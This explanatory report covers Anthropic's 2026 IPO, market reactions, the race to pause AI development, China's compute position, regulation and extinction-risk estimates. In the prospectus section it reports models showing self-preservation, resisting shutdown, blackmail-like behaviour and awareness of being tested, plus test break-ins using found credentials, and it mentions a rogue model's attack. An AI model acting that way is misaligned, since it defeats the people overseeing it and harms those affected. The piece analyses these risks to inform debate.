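The most concrete sign of what investors were prepared to do came from the chipmaker Nvidia. It was in preliminary talks to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic as an anchor investor, a large buyer whose early commitment encourages others. But Nvidia was an unusual investor, because AI companies spend much of their money on its chips, so it could profit from Anthropic's growth even if the shares did badly.

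Some AI shares fell on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Randall attributed this to concern that a slowdown across the industry would hurt other companies and reduce the use of AI. China Daily's *US stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) also linked the day's losses to the calls to slow down. According to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026), shares dropped sharply in the morning and then recovered much of the loss.

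The suggestion that AI companies might slow down appears to have moved the market more than the suggestion that AI might kill everyone. A slowdown would reduce orders for chips and data centres within months, and investors can estimate what those orders are worth. Gil Luria, an equity analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that even talk of a slowdown would necessarily deter investors. He pointed out that neither company had offered to cancel its IPO, stop increasing its use of computing power or stop training models.

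The weekly figures showed little sign of the fright. The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026) blamed gloomy AI executives for a "sell-off" in technology shares, but also reported that the Nasdaq had risen 0.7% over the week. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies from many industries, lost 1.7%.

On 21 September the Nasdaq rose another 2.3% to a record close. The chipmakers Intel and Advanced Micro Devices gained about 12% and about 10%. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) linked the rise to enthusiasm for AI, but also to lower interest rates on government debt and to a fall in oil prices as traders speculated about a breakthrough in Middle East talks.

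Investors had bought AI shares again within a week, but some commentators thought the conflict had only been postponed. The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic’s $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) suggested that shareholders' demands could clash with safety warnings from inside the industry. In August the fund managers could only wish that Amodei would say less, but after an IPO, unhappy shareholders could sell and publicly drive down the price.

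### The warning in the draft prospectus

On 28 September, less than three weeks after Semafor's joke, Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) described a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document in which a company tells potential shareholders about its business and risks. In the draft, which Reuters had seen, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

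The Straits Times, which carried the Reuters story, quoted more of the wording. Anthropic said its models could show "self-preserving behaviours", including attempts to "resist shutdown" and behaviour "resembling blackmail". It also said that a model's possible awareness of being tested created "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Coxon had described the same problem to Axios three weeks earlier.

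Other passages show why Anthropic might find it hard to slow down. The company said that new models drive its revenue and that frequent, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It could not say what return its spending on safety would bring. It had released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on pacing.

US shares fell on the day of the report, but investors had other bad news to react to. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) cited the war between the United States and Iran and an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model. That attack was a more immediate reason to fear AI than a sentence in a legal document. On 6 October, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq closed at record highs. *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (Xinhua, 2026) attributed the gains partly to a statement by the head of Advanced Micro Devices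 that demand for computing still exceeded supply.

Anthropic did not change course either. Wheatley (2026) repeated the warning on 1 October in *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'*, and cited a Bloomberg report that the company hoped to start formally marketing its shares by the week of 9 November. Wheatley called investors eager, but was more alarmed by the company's finances than investors seemed to be. In 2025 Anthropic had a net loss of more than $42 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion.

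The sentence about existential risk appears in the prospectus's risk factors, which describe things that could harm the business or make its shares lose value. Ordinary examples are a lawsuit, a new competitor or the loss of a large customer. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that every company that goes public has to disclose its risk factors. The law requires this because a company knows far more about its problems than people thinking of buying its shares. Direct Message News (2026) observes in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* that the company owes this duty only to those buyers, although a catastrophe would affect everyone else too.

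Companies also have a legal reason to list remote dangers. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the documents for a share offering leave out an important fact that the company had to disclose. Leaving out a danger could be very expensive if it happens, and listing it costs almost nothing, so a careful lawyer will include even a risk that hardly anyone at the company expects.

This makes the sentence weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe. The company did not have to ask its employees before writing it, and the word "could" covers a chance of one in two as well as one in ten thousand. The warning would also have been difficult to leave out by late September, because Hubinger's post already had tens of millions of views and a shareholder's lawyer would have quoted it in court if the prospectus had ignored the subject. The warning may therefore partly reflect the public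 statements of September, in which case it does not independently confirm them.

Still, the warnings went beyond routine legal caution. Reuters found that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Risk factors filled roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of the draft, compared with 48 pages describing the business. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and had to follow the same rules, used about 38 of 277 pages for risk factors. Those totals include ordinary financial risks, of which Anthropic had many, so the difference does not measure how much each company fears AI. It does suggest that Anthropic's leaders and lawyers chose to say more than the law required of SpaceX.

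The filing's statements of fact deserve more trust than its predictions because a court can check them. In the public version, filed in October, Anthropic described its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

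## The podcast's argument about the AI race, China and regulation, 9 October 2026

Shaughnessy argued on the podcast that Anthropic would change nothing by stopping work on new models, because other companies and China would continue. Arrington called the position a "catch-22". According to RuntimeWire, Arrington also suspected that rules on the pace of AI would protect the leading labs from competitors, and he doubted that AI start-ups could build a lasting advantage.

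### Why no lab wants to stop alone

The standard model in game theory for the trap Shaughnessy described is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or look after themselves, and neither can make the other cooperate. In the table, the players are Anthropic and its rivals, meaning every other lab, American or Chinese. The first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for Anthropic, and the second shows how good it is for the rivals. The numbers are illustrative.

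| | Rivals pause | Rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Anthropic races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players pause, they gain time to make AI safer. If only one races, it wins the prize and the other gets nothing. If both race, they both run the risk and neither gets far ahead.

Anthropic does better by racing than by pausing, whether its rivals pause (4 against 3) or race (1 against 0). The rivals face the same choice, so everyone races and gets 1, although each would have got 3 if all had paused.

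Shaughnessy was talking about the case in the right-hand column, where rivals race whatever Anthropic does. Pausing alone is a bad move in that case, because someone who fears superintelligence from any company gains little if a different company builds it. Many people inside the labs accept this. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter signed by lab employees, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally.

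But the table assumes that winning is worth 4, and a person who expects superintelligence to kill its makers too would not give it that value. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), offered different payoffs. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think things have about an 80% chance of going right if their company moves quickly, and 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance by 20 percentage points, so it looks like a bad choice even to people who care only about survival.

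Dearnaley gave no figure for what happens if everybody slows down. If it were 90%, and the figure if everybody races were 70%, a lab that cared only about survival would want to pause when its rivals paused (90% against 80%) and race when they raced (70% against 60%). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each player is willing to cooperate but needs to be sure that the others will too.

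The difference matters because the two games need different remedies. In a stag hunt, verification may be enough, since a player who can see that the others have paused has no reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players also need a penalty for cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and a caught cheat loses F points. Using the numbers in the table, racing is then worth 4 − pF on average against a rival who pauses and 1 − pF against one who races, while pausing is still worth 3 and 0. Pausing is better in both cases once pF exceeds 1. Inspectors therefore have to catch more than half of all cheats if the penalty is 2 points, and more than a quarter if it is 4.

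"Catch-22" is slightly too pessimistic a term. The catch in Joseph Heller's novel is a rule that blocks the only way out, whereas people in a prisoner's dilemma can get out, but only if they cooperate.

The table also treats the race as a single decision. Labs decide again with every model, so one of them can pause, watch the others and start again if nobody follows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes roughly this for the whole United States. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American labs would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

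Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more optimistic about what one company can do. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices at one lab put pressure on the others to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is a real way for one lab to affect its rivals, and Shaughnessy's argument leaves it out. It probably works better for practices that don't slow a lab down much, though. A rival can let in outside evaluators without falling behind, but it can't copy a long pause so easily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that by staying at the front to set an example, Anthropic also gives the others a reason to race.

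### How close China is

Shaughnessy predicts that China would not stop and assumes that it is close enough for this to matter. There is little evidence on whether China would stop. Amodei applauds White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline commits neither country to slowing down. An agreement would also have to cover many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens in China, so if one Chinese lab stopped, another could take its place. Any deal would have to go through the Chinese government.

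The evidence available on 9 October mostly supported Shaughnessy's view of how close China is. That day, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3% between the two countries' best models, the lowest on record. China Daily is state-run and has an obvious interest in the story, but Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, had found the same trend. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), its analysts measured a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

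But a percentage gap in test scores is a poor guide to a race. Scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy for the best models, and a small difference can take a long time to close. Estimates in months are more useful, and in November they moved the other way. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the Chinese lag at up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, thinks the American lead has grown from between three and six months to nine.

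These figures weaken the claim but don't refute it. With a nine-month lead, American labs could slow down for a few weeks and still be ahead. If they stopped for two years, China would very likely pass them, unless something slowed China too.

The hardware comparison is more lopsided. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye, who work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on each building. They estimated how much heat it could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. They estimated that the campus held the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip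 that is the industry's yardstick, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, though the figure could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Horinger is only one site, and they think two others in China probably match or slightly exceed it. But their other numbers suggest that the national shortage is real. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. Together they equal roughly 690,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of about 1.1 million. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) similarly expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

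China looks stronger when measured by data centre capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, which puts China at over 40% of the US level rather than 7%. But this measures electrical power, and some of those buildings do ordinary computing. Horinger has a group of buildings with too little cooling for powerful AI chips.

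The more important figure is for the foreign computing power that China rents over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, put it at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, 12 times the capacity of Horinger. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million. So until November, judging China's AI industry by its own data centres left out a very large part of it.

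The US government then extended its restrictions to rented chips. A rule that came into force on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule said it was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

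Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Operators must count linked data centres together. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, because the government fears the chips may end up in China.

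If officials enforce the rule strictly, it weakens Shaughnessy's argument more than the Horinger comparison does, because it could cut China off from most of the growth in that forecast. But it took effect six weeks after he spoke, and its results are not yet visible. It requires licences rather than imposing a ban, it does not cover models that Chinese labs have already trained, and the government is still taking public comments.

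Today's gap between American and Chinese models may be the wrong thing to measure. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They distinguish the abilities China develops at home from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and especially distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Chinese labs that distill American models would have less to learn if American labs stopped releasing better ones. An American pause would therefore slow China to some extent, even without an agreement, and Shaughnessy's "nothing" would be wrong. Nobody knows how large the slowdown would be, because nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

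### Anthropic delays a model

On 30 November, seven weeks after the podcast, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was a small version of the slowdown that Shaughnessy had called pointless. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

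He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even if Anthropic made no progress in that time, six weeks is about 12% to 23% of his own estimate of the lead over China.

Anthropic kept making progress because its other research continued. That is probably the main reason the AI Futures Project's model gave a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Researchers can spend the six weeks improving the methods they will use in January, so the new model starts later but may also be better.

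Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model for their own calculations in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

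| Measure | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | no estimate |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | about 2 months, to full automation of AI research | 126 days |

The waiting periods look more effective than the pretraining delay because the estimates assume that labs repeat them, and each wait slows the research that leads to the next model. The research doesn't stop, though. Gould and Bostock explain that it continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The estimates in both columns come from the same model of AI progress, so if its assumptions are wrong, all the estimates are wrong.

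Neither measure comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September pacing might add. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the only safe thing to do is stop the car. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down to 50, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

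Anthropic's delay was much narrower than the pause Shaughnessy was talking about, so the small estimate of two or three days supports him less than it appears to. Anthropic postponed one stage of work on one model. A company that stopped all its research would presumably lose more ground and slow the whole field by more. The forecast also measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the weights from theft, that may do more to keep China behind than a six-week head start would, since anyone who stole the weights would immediately have Anthropic's best model.

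A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested, more cynically, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend these weeks on the later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay slowed it very little. Outsiders cannot easily check this, a problem that verification would have to solve. Investors, at least, did not behave as if Anthropic had dropped out of the race. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

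### Whom the rules would protect

Arrington also distrusted a rule that would bind all the labs, the obvious answer if none will stop alone. He argued that when the leading labs set the pace, the rules protect them from competitors.

Economists call this regulatory capture. A government regulates an industry to protect the public, but the companies in it gain so much influence that the rules end up serving them instead. This can happen without bribery, because regulators need technical knowledge that mostly exists inside the industry, and a large company has far more reason than the average voter to follow the details of a rule.

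Arrington could make a good case from Amodei's own proposals, starting with their cost. Amodei wants frontier companies to carry out risk assessments, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. If this cost $50 million a year, it would take less than a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was above $65 billion in July, but half the money of a new lab that had raised $100 million.

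A company that is ahead also has less to lose from a slowdown than one that is trying to catch up, and it can keep selling its existing models in the meantime. Anthropic has begun voluntarily following parts of its proposed framework. If Congress made those parts law, Anthropic would already comply, while its competitors would have to change how they work. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chips for China, which may well be good for national security but also benefit Anthropic, because Chinese labs give away models that compete with Anthropic's.

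Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has kept calling for regulation even when this gets it accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

People who want binding rules can answer that these ones would be a poor way to keep competitors out, because they would fall mainly on the companies Arrington suspects. The proposed waiting period applies to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so a start-up that builds an app on another company's model would not have to wait. The leading lab would, and a competitor a few months behind would have time to catch up.

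Amodei also opposes two measures that a company seeking legal protection would normally want. He does not want federal law to stop states from passing stricter rules, writing that it should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also says that companies that comply with AI legislation should still be open to lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both.

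Lifland's support is also useful evidence, because he has no reason to protect Anthropic's market and thinks the company is doing too little. He backs the assessments, the audits and the evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block a company from releasing a dangerous model or even training one. He admits that officials would have to make contested judgments based on very immature science, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

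Arrington's suspicion is still a reasonable concern about how the rules would work. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved enough to match. Lifland prefers a limit on the computing power that companies can use for AI research. A lab's experts can argue for months about whether safety has improved enough, and they will usually know more than the regulator. A numerical limit on computing power would give them less room to argue. Worry about regulatory capture is a reason to choose rules that are simple to measure and to exempt small companies from the expensive ones, but it is a much weaker reason to have no rules.

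Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak. The New York legislator Alex Bores had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that succeeded in this would have captured the rules as much as one that used them against a start-up. If Congress did nothing, the biggest labs could still set the pace themselves, which is what Arrington objected to.

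### Can an AI start-up have a moat?

Arrington's doubts about start-ups were about what investors call a moat, an advantage that stops competitors from taking a company's customers or forcing down its prices. A social network has a moat because people want to be where their friends are, and a company that stores a bank's records has one because moving them is expensive and risky.

Many AI start-ups write software around a model that they rent from a lab such as Anthropic. Their competitors can rent the same model, and the lab can add a start-up's best feature to its own product. AI has also made software much easier to copy, because if a start-up can use it to build a product in a month, so can a competitor. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei writes that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming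 at the big AI labs.

Cheap models do not solve this, because they lower costs for every competitor as well as for the start-up, and customers soon expect lower prices. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, have the same effect. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a series of striking Chinese open-weight releases. Such models free a start-up from depending on one American lab, but its rivals can use them too.

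In principle, the same models threaten the labs, because many customers should switch if a free model is almost as good as an expensive one. An earlier GLM model reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents in the summer, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes the Chinese approach as leaner than the American one, though perhaps with somewhat weaker performance. Gul writes that DeepSeek, a then little-known Chinese lab, wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares in early 2025.

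So far, too few customers have switched to cheaper models for it to show in Anthropic's sales, which grew about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and July 2026. Customers are evidently willing to pay for the best model even when a cheaper one is nearly as good. This makes sense for difficult work, where a mistake can cost much more than the model does.

But high revenue doesn't protect Anthropic from competition. It has to keep releasing better models to keep those customers, and its American competitors are only months behind. Its advantage would shrink if it stopped spending sums that almost nobody else can raise. The US government may be helping it, however. If the November chip rule holds Chinese labs back, the free models will improve more slowly, and start-ups that hoped to avoid the leading labs' prices will have fewer alternatives.

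A start-up can still have a moat, but it will probably come from something other than the AI, such as exclusive data, a licence that takes years to get, or a very large number of users. The Chinese company ByteDance has 345 million monthly users for its Doubao assistant, and a rival with a slightly better model would not win them over easily. Arrington is therefore probably right about start-ups that only add a thin layer of software to a rented model, and too pessimistic about the rest.

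Arrington has money at stake in several of these arguments. He invests in start-ups and crypto, and young companies generally do better with fewer rules, so his suspicion of regulation fits his interests. His doubts about moats are more believable because they are awkward for a start-up investor, although one who specialises in crypto might not mind if money left AI for other things.

The episode's title, "It's Not AI Doom, It's a Fourth Turning", places all this in the crisis phase of a much longer cycle. Investing 101's *Venture Capital's Fourth Turning* explains that each of Howe and Strauss's cycles lasts about 80 to 100 years, and that the latest began in 1946 with a "High", a period of strong institutions. The theory may describe the anger and distrust around AI in 2026 quite well, but it can't rule out doom, because Howe and Strauss drew their pattern from crises that people survived.

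## Whether other evidence supports the six-month claim

There is good evidence that people at Anthropic fear AI catastrophe and that AI is improving very quickly, but no public evidence for a forecast that everyone will be dead within six months. Even the gloomiest forecasters expect AI research to be automated in 2027 and do not give a date for extinction.

### The dinner guest and Coxon

No known source connects the dinner story to Coxon's thread, though the podcast came out a month after the thread and both involve an Anthropic researcher who sounds afraid of AI. There is no public evidence that the dinner guest was Coxon, knew him or had read the thread, and it is unclear whether Shaughnessy and Arrington discussed it.

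The date of the dinner is unknown. If it took place after 8 September, the guest had almost certainly heard about the thread and may have been repeating what the whole company was talking about. If it was earlier, the remark is a separate sign of the same fear.

| | Coxon's thread | The dinner remark |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Named | Unnamed |
| How it reached the public | Coxon posted it himself | Shaughnessy retold it from memory |
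| Colleagues' response | Hubinger and Marks agreed under their own names | No colleague has publicly confirmed it |
| Period | By the end of the decade | Six months |
| Probability | AI "could" kill everyone | None given |

Coxon's thread is better testimony than Arrington's interview on every count, but it makes a more modest claim. Arrington's six-month claim is more extreme and would need stronger evidence than Coxon's.

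Coxon later went a little further than he had in the thread. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he told the BBC that failing to slow AI development soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term. This is the closest he came to the dinner guest's remark, but it applies only if development doesn't slow soon, and "near term" could mean several years.

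### What a 10% risk means for six months

Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. This is the most useful number from inside Anthropic because it covers a specific period, so readers can convert it into a six-month risk if they make the simplifying assumption that the danger is the same in every half-year.

Ten years contain 20 half-years. If the risk in each one is q, humanity survives all 20 with probability (1 − q)^20. That has to equal 1 − P, where P is the risk over the whole ten years, so

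q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/20)

If P is 10%, the twentieth root of 0.9 is about 0.9947, so the risk in any six-month period is about 0.5%, or roughly 1 in 190.

| Risk over ten years | Risk in any six months |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 99.99% | 37% |

Amodei's range for the chance of a catastrophic outcome goes up to 25%, and Yampolskiy's figure is 99.99%. If both mean extinction within ten years, even someone as pessimistic as Yampolskiy would expect to survive the next six months. Someone who saw a 50% chance of extinction in every six-month period would have to put the chance of surviving the decade at about one in a million.

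Hubinger gave only a lower bound, as CBS News rightly made clear in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His actual estimate could fall in any row of the table. Coxon's "strong chance" is even vaguer. If he meant 50% by the end of 2030, which is about eight and a half six-month periods away, the risk in each period would be about 8%.

The assumption of an even spread is also doubtful, because the danger depends on how capable AI is, and that is changing fast. If the risk doubled every year and still added up to 10% over the decade, the risk in the first six months would be only about 1 in 23,000. But someone who thinks the danger will come when AI takes over AI research, and expects that in 2027, would put much more of the risk early on. Even if the whole 10% fell within the next six months, the chance of survival would still be 90%, so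 a researcher could be as worried as Hubinger, and expect the danger unusually early, without expecting to die.

### What Anthropic's staff believe

An anonymous survey asking employees how likely they think extinction is, and by when, would settle the claim about "most people in Anthropic". Neither Anthropic nor anyone else appears to have done one.

Two studies of Anthropic from the autumn of 2026 were not designed to test the six-month claim. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) looks at how AI has changed work and hiring at the company, and its main findings do not cover beliefs about risk. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and interviewed employees, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). METR's aim, however, was to find out how much AI was speeding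 up the company's research.

Anthropic also does not seem to have replied to the podcast, but that means very little, since a company has no obvious reason to answer an anonymous anecdote on a crypto show.

The remaining evidence is what people have said publicly, mostly in September. Marks thought senior staff were the most concerned, and Anna Wang called Coxon's view common among her peers. In a broadcast interview excerpted in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, Coxon said the fear was "completely genuine". He added that his former colleagues were just as sincere when "begging to be regulated", and that they would love an international body to let them proceed at a reasonable pace.

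This last point counts against the six-month deadline. Governments rarely create an international body in six months, so people who are relying on one presumably think there is more time than that, although they might be doing so out of desperation.

Anthropic's plans are also evidence against the claim. In September Amodei wrote of gaining an extra year or two, and in November the company moved the start of a training run to January. Neither plan makes much sense if the leadership expects everyone to be dead by April. This is weaker evidence about ordinary employees, who did not make those plans and may go on working normally whatever they expect.

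### How fast AI is improving

A researcher at Anthropic could still have had good reasons in early October to think that something dramatic was close, because staff at the labs see models before the public does. For example, according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, then its best public model.

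The best outside look at what Anthropic's staff were seeing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR combined the results of many tests into one score and tracked how quickly Anthropic's models improved on it. According to 凤凰网, the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the ratio ranged from 1.1, or almost no change, to 2.9.

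METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. If that guess is right, this is the beginning of recursive self-improvement. But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to keep it from other AI developers. METR wrote that its researchers and Anthropic's had "significant uncertainty" about what they had seen.

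A second measurement uses public models. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) helped to introduce the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it was around 50 minutes for the best models and had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

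At one doubling every 3.6 months, the figure grows about 3.2 times in six months, so if the trend holds, 27 hours becomes roughly 86 hours by May 2027. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be 49 hours. The faster trend gives about 65 hours by 9 April, the latest the claim's six months could end if taken exactly.

So in half a year the best models might go from doing tasks that take a skilled person most of a working week to doing tasks that take two weeks. That would be extraordinary, and it would change a lot of jobs. But a model with an 86-hour horizon would still fail half of the 86-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and on knowing the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for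 a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project might need less time.

The models were also much weaker on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next requires this kind of judgment, so the weakness may hold back AI research even while coding improves. The weakness may not last, though, because the models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

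### From fast progress to extinction

METR's assessment persuaded some well-known forecasters to bring their dates forward. The AI Futures Project had published a scenario called AI 2027, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's figures that AI was already progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past, five months earlier than in the scenario.

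Their main forecast is of when what they call a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They tried several methods of estimating the date.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their computer model, fitted to the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
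| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing help from each gain in test scores | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |

Only the first of these dates falls before 9 April 2027. That date moved later when they also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. All things considered, they all thought the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work by the end of that year.

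These dates are not very stable. In less than three months Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works on the forecasts, went from a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 to thinking that one would probably arrive in 2027. Even in his version of the model, the most aggressive, the speed-up that METR's figures implied had less than a 4% chance of happening. Earlier in the year, progress had been slower than forecast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Since professional AI forecasters revise their dates by a year or more within a few months, an exact number of months mentioned over dinner deserves little weight.

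An interview with Kokotajlo also shows how easily a listener can mistake a forecast about AI for a forecast of death. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast interview from 27 November, Patel (2026) introduced him as someone who believes AI is likely to kill us all within the next few years. Kokotajlo immediately replied that he does not think we will "probably all be dead in a couple years". He thinks people will probably lose control by then, with misaligned AIs "running the show", unless the companies slow down substantially. Patel regularly interviews AI researchers and still confused the two forecasts, so Shaughnessy could have done so as well.

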